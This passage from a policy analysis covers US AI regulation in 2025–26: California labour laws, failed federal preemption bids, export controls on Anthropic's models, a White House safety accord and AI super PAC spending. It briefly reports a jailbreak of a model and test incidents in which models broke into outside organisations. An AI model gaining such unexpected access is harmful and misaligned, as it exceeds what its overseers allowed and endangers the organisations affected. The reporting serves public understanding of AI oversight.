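Unions used a different threat, which was to withhold their support if Newsom ran for president. He can't run for governor again, but he is widely expected to run for president in 2028. Early in 2026 labour leaders told him that their support would depend on what he did with nine AI bills. He signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected healthcare workers (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, still said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement, so unions can withhold one if he disappoints them later.

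The main successor to SB 7 was SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) explains that it bans firing or disciplining workers on the basis of AI alone. If an employer relies primarily on AI, a human reviewer must back up the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employer must also notify the affected worker in writing and provide a human contact. Employers now have to send this notice after a particular dismissal or punishment, so the café no longer has to send one just for using its shift planner.

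Other laws in the package ban AI that predicts workers' emotions and require employers to disclose when AI caused a mass layoff. Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at Berkeley's Labor Center, called the package "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

SB 947's narrower text may have mattered as much as the election. Newsom had named the defects in SB 7, and SB 947 fixed the main one. In 2025 he was already expected to run for president, yet he vetoed several union bills. In his last year as governor, however, unions had made their support explicitly conditional. The two vetoes show that the threat to withhold support had limits.

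### Lawsuits, and what campaigners could win

Lawsuits over deaths attract publicity by giving reporters names, documents and court dates. They also raise companies' costs under existing law. A developer that already faces juries has less to lose from a new statute, and may want one that defines reasonable care. SB 1119 doesn't offer that protection, because it leaves other legal claims intact.

Still, the Setzer and Raine lawsuits began before the October 2025 veto, so they were not enough by themselves to change the outcome. Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion with California and 28 other states over children's use of social media was not enough either. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) places it only weeks before the September signings, long after the Senate had passed SB 1119 unanimously. The settlement may have made it easier for Newsom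 to sign a separate law against addictive social media feeds for under-16s, which Meta criticised.

Child-safety groups and unions could not get their preferred bills enacted in 2025, even with large majorities behind AB 1064. Child-safety groups also could not block SB 243 or stop legislators from weakening it. In 2026 both movements won substantial laws after softening their demands and gaining a way to impose consequences for refusal. Their ability to block measures is less clear. Critics of the joint ballot measure wanted it gone and got that outcome, but business groups also wanted the matter back in the legislature.

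These cases support the weak claim that a rule needs a powerful organised interest behind it, though the vetoes show that such backing isn't enough. They provide less evidence on whether AI companies can block rules they oppose, because OpenAI supported SB 1119 before it passed, and SB 947 binds employers, most of which don't develop AI. A better test would have been a version of SB 1119 with the broader right to sue, sent to Newsom over OpenAI's objection.

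## Washington: failed attempts to override state laws, and controls imposed without Congress

Congress could override every state law described so far with a single statute. In 2025, big technology firms and White House officials twice tried and failed to get Congress to block state AI rules. In 2026, the administration restricted some of the most powerful models without a new vote in Congress.

### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

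In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The clause offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule limits it to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state AI laws doesn't obviously affect either. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop regulating AI.

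Axios reported that this solution backfired. Opponents warned that its wording also endangered all $42 billion of BEAD, an existing federal broadband programme 84 times the size of the new fund. The possible loss of that money gave state officials with no strong views on AI a reason to object.

The ban was a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and venture capital firms such as a16z, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported it, but Trump did not endorse it publicly. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after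 complaints from states*).

The opposing coalition was much broader. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, counted 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the ban. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. State legislators from both parties also objected. CalMatters lists the Teamsters union, the civil-rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's death, wrote to Congress along with other bereaved parents.

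These groups would have struggled to write an AI law together, but they only had to agree that states should stay free to write their own. The governors and attorneys general were also defending their states' powers, so they had reason to fight even if they had little interest in AI.

### How close the 99–1 vote was

On the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn, the ban's loudest Republican critic. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws that protect children, as well as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Nashville's music industry had championed that act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

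Critics said the compromise left a loophole because it would still have limited any state rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company sued by a singer over a cloned voice could have argued that the ELVIS Act was such a burden.

The deal lasted about a day. By Monday night Blackburn had abandoned it and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing to delete the whole ban. Shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Cruz himself voted for deletion. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted to keep the ban.

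The opposition was much smaller than the lopsided vote suggests. Once the ban was going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them were enough to delete the ban if every Democrat voted the same way. CalMatters attributes the defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters, a slim Republican majority and united Democrats.

Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, though he had an obvious reason to blame her rather than his own drafting. But Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and opposed the ban, also said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. The result was probably in doubt, since people on both sides thought so.

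Blackburn mattered for more than her own vote. If she had accepted that children and musicians were safe, other Republicans could have cited her approval when supporting the ban. The music industry is small nationally but has a lot of influence with a senator from Tennessee, which fits Callander's point about where voters live.

This time the AI companies wanted a new law, so their opponents needed only one veto player to block it. The defeat shows that rich companies with allies in the White House can fail to get a law they want, but it is weak evidence about whether they can block one they dislike.

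### A second defeat and an executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn by seeking to add it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated clauses because Congress passes one every year. This time Trump endorsed the attempt. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* described a coalition against preemption that ranged from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. It argued that preemption without a meaningful federal standard was "dead in the water". Two defeats are limited evidence for this, but the main House proposals for preemption since then have all included federal safety duties.

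On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursued part of the same goal without Congress. The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to contest state AI laws. It also cut off some BEAD money from states with "onerous" AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. To override one, the federal government needs an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to issue it. The task force can also sue to have a state law struck down as unconstitutional, but a lawsuit takes time and may fail.

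The order had effects long before any such ruling. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, and Virginia's legislators shelved most of their AI bills, partly because they feared losing broadband money. State legislators who think this financial threat is illegal may still not want to risk losing more than a billion dollars. The Senate had rejected much the same threat in July.

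In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The commission's theory was still untested in late November.

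### Audits in exchange for preemption

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

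In return, it offered federal safety rules similar to the states'. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, which it defined much as California does. Violations would have cost up to $1 million per day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Frontier developers would also have faced outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

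On paper, this was more than California or New York required, and the audits would have been twice as frequent as in Illinois. Trahan's office said the three states' frontier safety laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft turned the existing minimum in state laws into the maximum. ARI had already started running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it gave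 too little protection to justify preemption.

Their objection is stronger than the draft's list of duties might suggest. Only states have passed frontier safety laws in the US, and Illinois had just shown that one state could improve on another's law. AI could change a lot during a three-year freeze, and Congress might have failed to update the rules in that time. Supporters of the draft could answer that it would have required audits nationwide, while a campaign in every state legislature might take longer and achieve less.

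Development was also hard to distinguish from use. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It is less clear whether the draft would override a duty to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, because a company might meet that duty by retraining the model, which sounds like development, or by filtering conversations, which sounds like use.

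House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry groups opposed it too. The sponsors had found a compromise between the two parties without winning the support of the organised interests on either side.

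### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over a floor

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller, stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It kept the risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Trahan was one of five original co-sponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

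The new bill's preemption clause was also narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their rules on protecting minors, on organisations that deploy AI, and on state purchasing.

By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, one House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

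On 19 November, with Democrats due to take control of the House in January, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. The bill proposes "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and leave stronger ones in place. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would follow.

A federal law giving developers 15 days to report an incident would override the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois if it set a ceiling on state rules, but not if it set a floor. Many cases would be harder to judge. For example, if a state required a detailed audit every two years and federal law required a brief one every year, somebody would have to decide which protects people more.

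| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Federal safety rules in return | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | ten years, later five in a failed compromise | none | Senate deleted it, 99–1 |
| Defence bill, 2025 | broad preemption | no meaningful standard | sponsors gave up |
| June 2026 draft | three years, for laws on developing models | risk plans and two audits a year | sponsors replaced it with a narrower bill |
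| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | no new duties for developers in three areas | risk plans, audits, incident reports | no House vote |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | overrides only weaker state laws | updated version of the July duties | summary only |

Over about eighteen months, the sponsors of these proposals offered more regulation and asked for less preemption. That is a gain for the coalition defending state laws, though it has not yet produced a federal safety rule. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members arrive in January will lapse, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

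The floor may also lose the bill some support. A developer that wants a single national rulebook gains much less from a federal law if Illinois can still add to it. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto. His administration has asked for a light national standard, which is close to the opposite of a floor that lets all fifty states add their own rules.

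### Two models withdrawn without a vote

While Congress argued, the administration found that it could control frontier models with powers it already had. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

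On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system giving the government access to new frontier models before release. He had earlier declined to sign a similar draft because he thought it too regulatory. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic of the order who said the main change was to shorten the review period from 90 days to 30, and who saw the order as a major win for officials worried about safety and a loss for Sacks and his allies. Most of that dispute happened inside the administration, where outside groups had no vote and little chance to see the text.

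Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls restrict which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of them were foreign. The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

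The Commerce Department took two models off the market without new legislation or the company's consent. No legislature in this comparison has imposed anything as drastic on a frontier developer. SB 1047 might have come close, but Newsom vetoed it. The strong claim that safety provisions need developers' acceptance can apply only to new laws, because an executive that already has a suitable power can act alone.

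It is disputed whether the power was suitable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary", saying that officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold and had apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It also objected that export law was never designed for this purpose. A statute could have required evidence of danger, set a time limit and given the company a right to appeal.

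The government may have had motives other than safety. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to label the company a "supply chain risk". The order could have come from a wish to punish Anthropic or from alarm about a hacking tool. A grudge alone is less likely, because officials soon also held back a model made by OpenAI, a company they were on better terms with.

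### A voluntary scheme that companies hesitate to refuse

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limit. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The June order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is nonetheless voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On this view, the government gets most of the effect of a licence by making requests that it could back with export controls.

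The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank with many other complaints about Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main complaint is that Congress never explicitly authorized the president to decide when companies may release models. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) made a similar criticism before the export controls, describing an order that rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts.

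OpenAI's cooperation is poor evidence that it liked the scheme, because it had other reasons to agree. It was already discussing its plans with officials, and a delay of less than two weeks did it much less harm than a forced withdrawal would have.

The administration reportedly finished the rules for the scheme in early August and refused to publish them. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The rules were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that outsiders did not know which models they covered or who had access to them (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are one analyst's view, although it is easy to confirm that the rules were unpublished.

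Officials could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the right of appeal without revealing the test for hacking ability. They have a plausible reason to keep the test itself secret, since publishing it could help a hostile government or show a developer how to stay just under the limit. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warned that a threshold based on training computation alone would miss models that become more dangerous through later, cheaper training. Outsiders can't tell whether the secret rules rely on such a threshold.

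Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party, but not the other, early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, a rival party or company would have no published rule to cite in a complaint.

Conner asked whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If they do, Britain's AI Security Institute, which relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, could lose early access to American models under rules that British ministers may never have seen.

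### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI safety. It contained four commitments but no dates for meeting them. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, and agreed on deadlines.

By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording fits the summer's incidents, when models broke into outside organisations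 during tests. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It also sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report a year later.

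| | Export controls on Anthropic | Pre-release access scheme | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | ordered 2 June, reportedly finished in August | signed in September, deadlines set in December |
| Basis | existing export law | executive order | companies' promises |
| Binding | yes | formally voluntary | no |
| What the public can read | no agreed danger threshold | the order, but not the detailed rules | commitments and deadlines |
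| Who could end it | Commerce Department | the president | the president, or any company for itself |

Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, which is tied to a binding law. This suggests that signing the accord commits a company to little. Meta may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a government that had recently forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. The unspoken threat of similar treatment gives the accord more force than its text does, but only while the president wants to use that threat.

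These measures were quick to adopt because each needed the consent of only one veto player, in Tsebelis's terms, and they are easy to undo because that player can also drop them alone. The president could abandon the accord quickly, and a successor would have no duty to continue it. Repealing the Illinois audit law, by contrast, would take both chambers and the governor.

Illinois can enforce its audit requirement in court, but those audits don't start until 2028. Until then, the accord may be the main reason an American AI company hires an outside safety auditor, and a company can legally go back on its commitment to the accord.

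## The 2026 US elections: what AI money bought

While Congress argued over preemption, AI executives, investors and companies tried to influence who would be elected to it in November 2026. They funded rival networks of super PACs, some favoring lighter AI rules and others stricter ones. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

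### The networks and their funders

Leading the Future, the first of the big networks, started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm a16z, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The network wants a single national AI law that overrides state rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that the network's backers wanted to defeat legislators who push for tougher rules. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

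OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law during the same election cycle, so a legislator could reasonably wonder whether its lobbyists' statements or its president's donations better reflected the company's position.

Public First started some months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants binding rules for frontier developers and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported one gift of $20 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the group from spending its money on elections, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's restriction only partly separates its money from the campaigns, because a gift that pays for policy work lets the nonprofit spend other donations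 on candidates.

Unions and tech workers funded groups that attacked candidates whom the industry had helped. Guardrails Alliance drew support from AI-industry employees and two unions, the AFT and the AAUP, which represent teachers and professors. The leaders of a similar group, Tomorrow Together, included Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups wanted legislators to treat the industry's support as a liability, and Guardrails said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic".

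### How much they spent

Published totals range from about $72 million to more than $180 million, mainly because they count different things. Gage uses the newsletter Transformer's tracker of super PAC spending. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) uses the writer Molly White's tracker, which presumably includes a slightly different set of committees. Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026) reports how much the committees had raised. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up what AI companies and donors gave, including gifts to nonprofits that do not disclose their donors.

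| Total | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | spending for or against candidates | 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | spending across 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November | Stan |
| $107 million | money raised, of which $55.5 million had gone on federal races | mid-August | Chenoweth |
| over $180 million | gifts to super PACs and nonprofits | late September | Campaign Legal Center |

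The total of about $110 million is therefore most likely the amount raised rather than spent. Leading the Future alone finished with just over $20 million unspent. The spending totals may still rise a little, because the committees' post-election reports were not due until 3 December.

According to Gage's figures, groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent groups that wanted lighter ones, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Many donors to the groups that wanted stricter rules also worked in AI.

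### New York's 12th district

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for the seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, which is slightly less than the sum of those figures and about two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

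Bores lost to Micah Lasher by a few thousand votes. Leading the Future had beaten its main target but gained little in policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres.

Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him. This is plausible, since the attacks made a little-known state legislator famous. But Public First's $15 million could also explain much of his rise. The attacks, the publicity and the supportive ads all reached voters in the same few months, so nobody can say how he would have done without any one of them.

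### Punish one, warn the rest

The spending against Bores makes more sense as a warning to other politicians. A network doesn't have to attack every opponent if attacking one keeps the others quiet. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a huge fund, spent heavily against a few candidates who favoured strict rules, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. It claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024.

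The threat weakens as more legislators ignore it. With $20 million, Leading the Future could pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. If only two legislators sponsor strict AI bills, both should expect to be targeted, but if forty do, each has about a one-in-twenty chance of being targeted.

Some Democrats did hear the warning. In *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, Wilkins quoted the view that for many of them it would be "easier to say nothing". Deterrence is hard to measure because a legislator who drops an idea before filing a bill leaves no record.

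The visible evidence mostly points the other way. In Utah, the White House had pressed Republican legislator Doug Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his state Senate campaign, won in the June primaries and promised to continue. In Illinois, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the March primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Two months later, the Illinois House passed the audit law unanimously, though OpenAI's support had made that an easy vote.

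Candidates for Congress and governor also paid for ads attacking the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with ads about AI or tech accountability, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running such ads. Still, candidates who feared the industry's money probably wouldn't have bought them. One ad attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for having an AI super PAC's support.

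### The November results

| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | safe seats; Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (Republicans) |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener (Democrats); Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer (Republicans) |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | all their targets lost | none |

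Leading the Future's largest loss was in South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Graham according to Stan, or $3.2 million according to Gage. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three bets on competitive general elections, all lost, but that description fits at least one of them, Buckhout's, only loosely. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the network spent its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary, which she won.

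The Democrats backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in the US House. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all eleven of their targets, but this counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he is on both groups' lists. They had ten targets between them, nine of whom were Republicans.

### Money or a Democratic wave?

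Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans and won Senate races in states such as Kansas and Texas. With one exception, the 13 candidates named in the first two rows of the table won if they were Democrats and lost if they were Republicans. Public First backed candidates in both parties to support AI safety, but whether they won still depended almost entirely on their party.

Safe seats make win rates even less informative. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, which boasted of winning about 92 per cent of its races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. That may earn some gratitude from the winners, but it doesn't change who gets elected.

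The networks also chose their targets, often when they could already tell who was likely to win. Groups that attacked vulnerable Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans would have had an excellent record even if no voter had seen their ads. The best exception to this trend is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles who lost after Guardrails opposed him, but one race is weak evidence that the spending changed results.

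The November tallies can't show what the money did because they have no comparison group of similar candidates in similar districts who received no AI money. Suppose Democrats gained six points on average in close districts without AI money and seven in close districts where Public First helped them. The money might then have added one point, provided Public First hadn't picked the stronger candidates.

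Many of the ads weren't about AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A vote won by either ad doesn't show what the voter thinks about AI regulation.

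By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Sledge's sources thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future says it is focused on the 2028 elections.

### What voters said about AI

Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, the facilities that train and run AI models. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a later count of 45 measures, of which the industry still won only one. Some measures banned or paused construction. Others were narrower, such as one in Perry, Ohio, that put conditions on large operators seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

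The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The mayor disputed that this was a referendum on data centres, and the measure would not have affected the one already planned there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

These votes are strong evidence that people don't want a data centre next door, but weak evidence that they want frontier safety rules. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributed the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, which auditing a model's safety plan would not reduce. The places that voted were also not a random sample, since towns with an unpopular project nearby are the most likely to hold such a vote.

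Exit polls have a similar problem because they can group different concerns together. In NBC's, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure would include both people worried about electricity bills and people worried about engineered pandemics. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans opposed having one built in their area but still voted Republican.

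Analysts disagree about how much AI helped Democrats. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes their victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI did not decide votes outside some local contests. The CBS finding about Republicans fits Hashim's view better. But legislators may respond to voters' anger without knowing exactly what it is about, and passing a frontier safety law is one way to show they have acted on AI.

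### Congress from January 2027

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers. Ted Cruz, who led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI, will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor, so the party can block a preemption bill without Republican help.

Passing a law is harder. The day after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even with 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. They would also need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

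Hashim predicts that early in 2027 Congress will nonetheless pass a bill that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He argues that members now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump may want to change course after such a defeat. The first argument is the best supported, while the last depends on Trump's mood.

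Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to split, because the Democrats who won are very different from one another and have little consensus on what to do. If Democrats do agree, they could attach safety rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, to which supporters of preemption tried to attach their own proposal in 2025. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto the whole bill.

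## Do safety rules pass only when large AI companies accept them?

Democrats in the new Congress may have to choose between a safety bill that leading AI companies support and a stricter one that those companies oppose. No US state has yet kept a frontier safety law that most leading developers openly fought. The EU has come closest to keeping one.

### The cases side by side

The table gives positions close to each decision. A dash means that a position is unclear or that the column does not apply.

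| Measure | Type of rule | Leading AI companies | Trade groups and other organised interests | Executive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK copyright exception, 2024–26 | looser copyright | OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a broader one | creative industries against | proposed it, then retreated | dropped |
| UK frontier safety bill | safety duties | no draft to react to | safety groups and MPs' committees for | promised it, then delayed | never introduced |
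| EU duties on general-purpose models, 2023 | testing, risk reduction, incident reports | American firms, Mistral and Aleph Alpha against | AI researchers for | France, Germany and Italy wanted voluntary codes | passed in narrower form |
| EU high-risk rules, 2025–26 | duties on makers and deployers | Mistral wanted a delay | European industry wanted a delay | Commission proposed a delay | delayed 12 to 16 months |
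| SB 1047, California, 2024 | duty of care, audits | Google, Meta and OpenAI against; Anthropic mildly for | business lobby against; safety groups and actors' union for | Newsom against | vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | disclosure | Anthropic for; Google, Meta and OpenAI silent | trade groups against; unions and safety groups for | Newsom wanted a light law | signed after cuts |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025–26 | limits on release, later disclosure | OpenAI wanted California's text | start-ups wanted cuts; safety groups for | Hochul rewrote it | signed, then cut back |
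| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | shield from liability | OpenAI for, then withdrew; Anthropic against | — | — | died in committee |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | disclosure, audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for | trade groups against; safety groups for | Pritzker for | signed |
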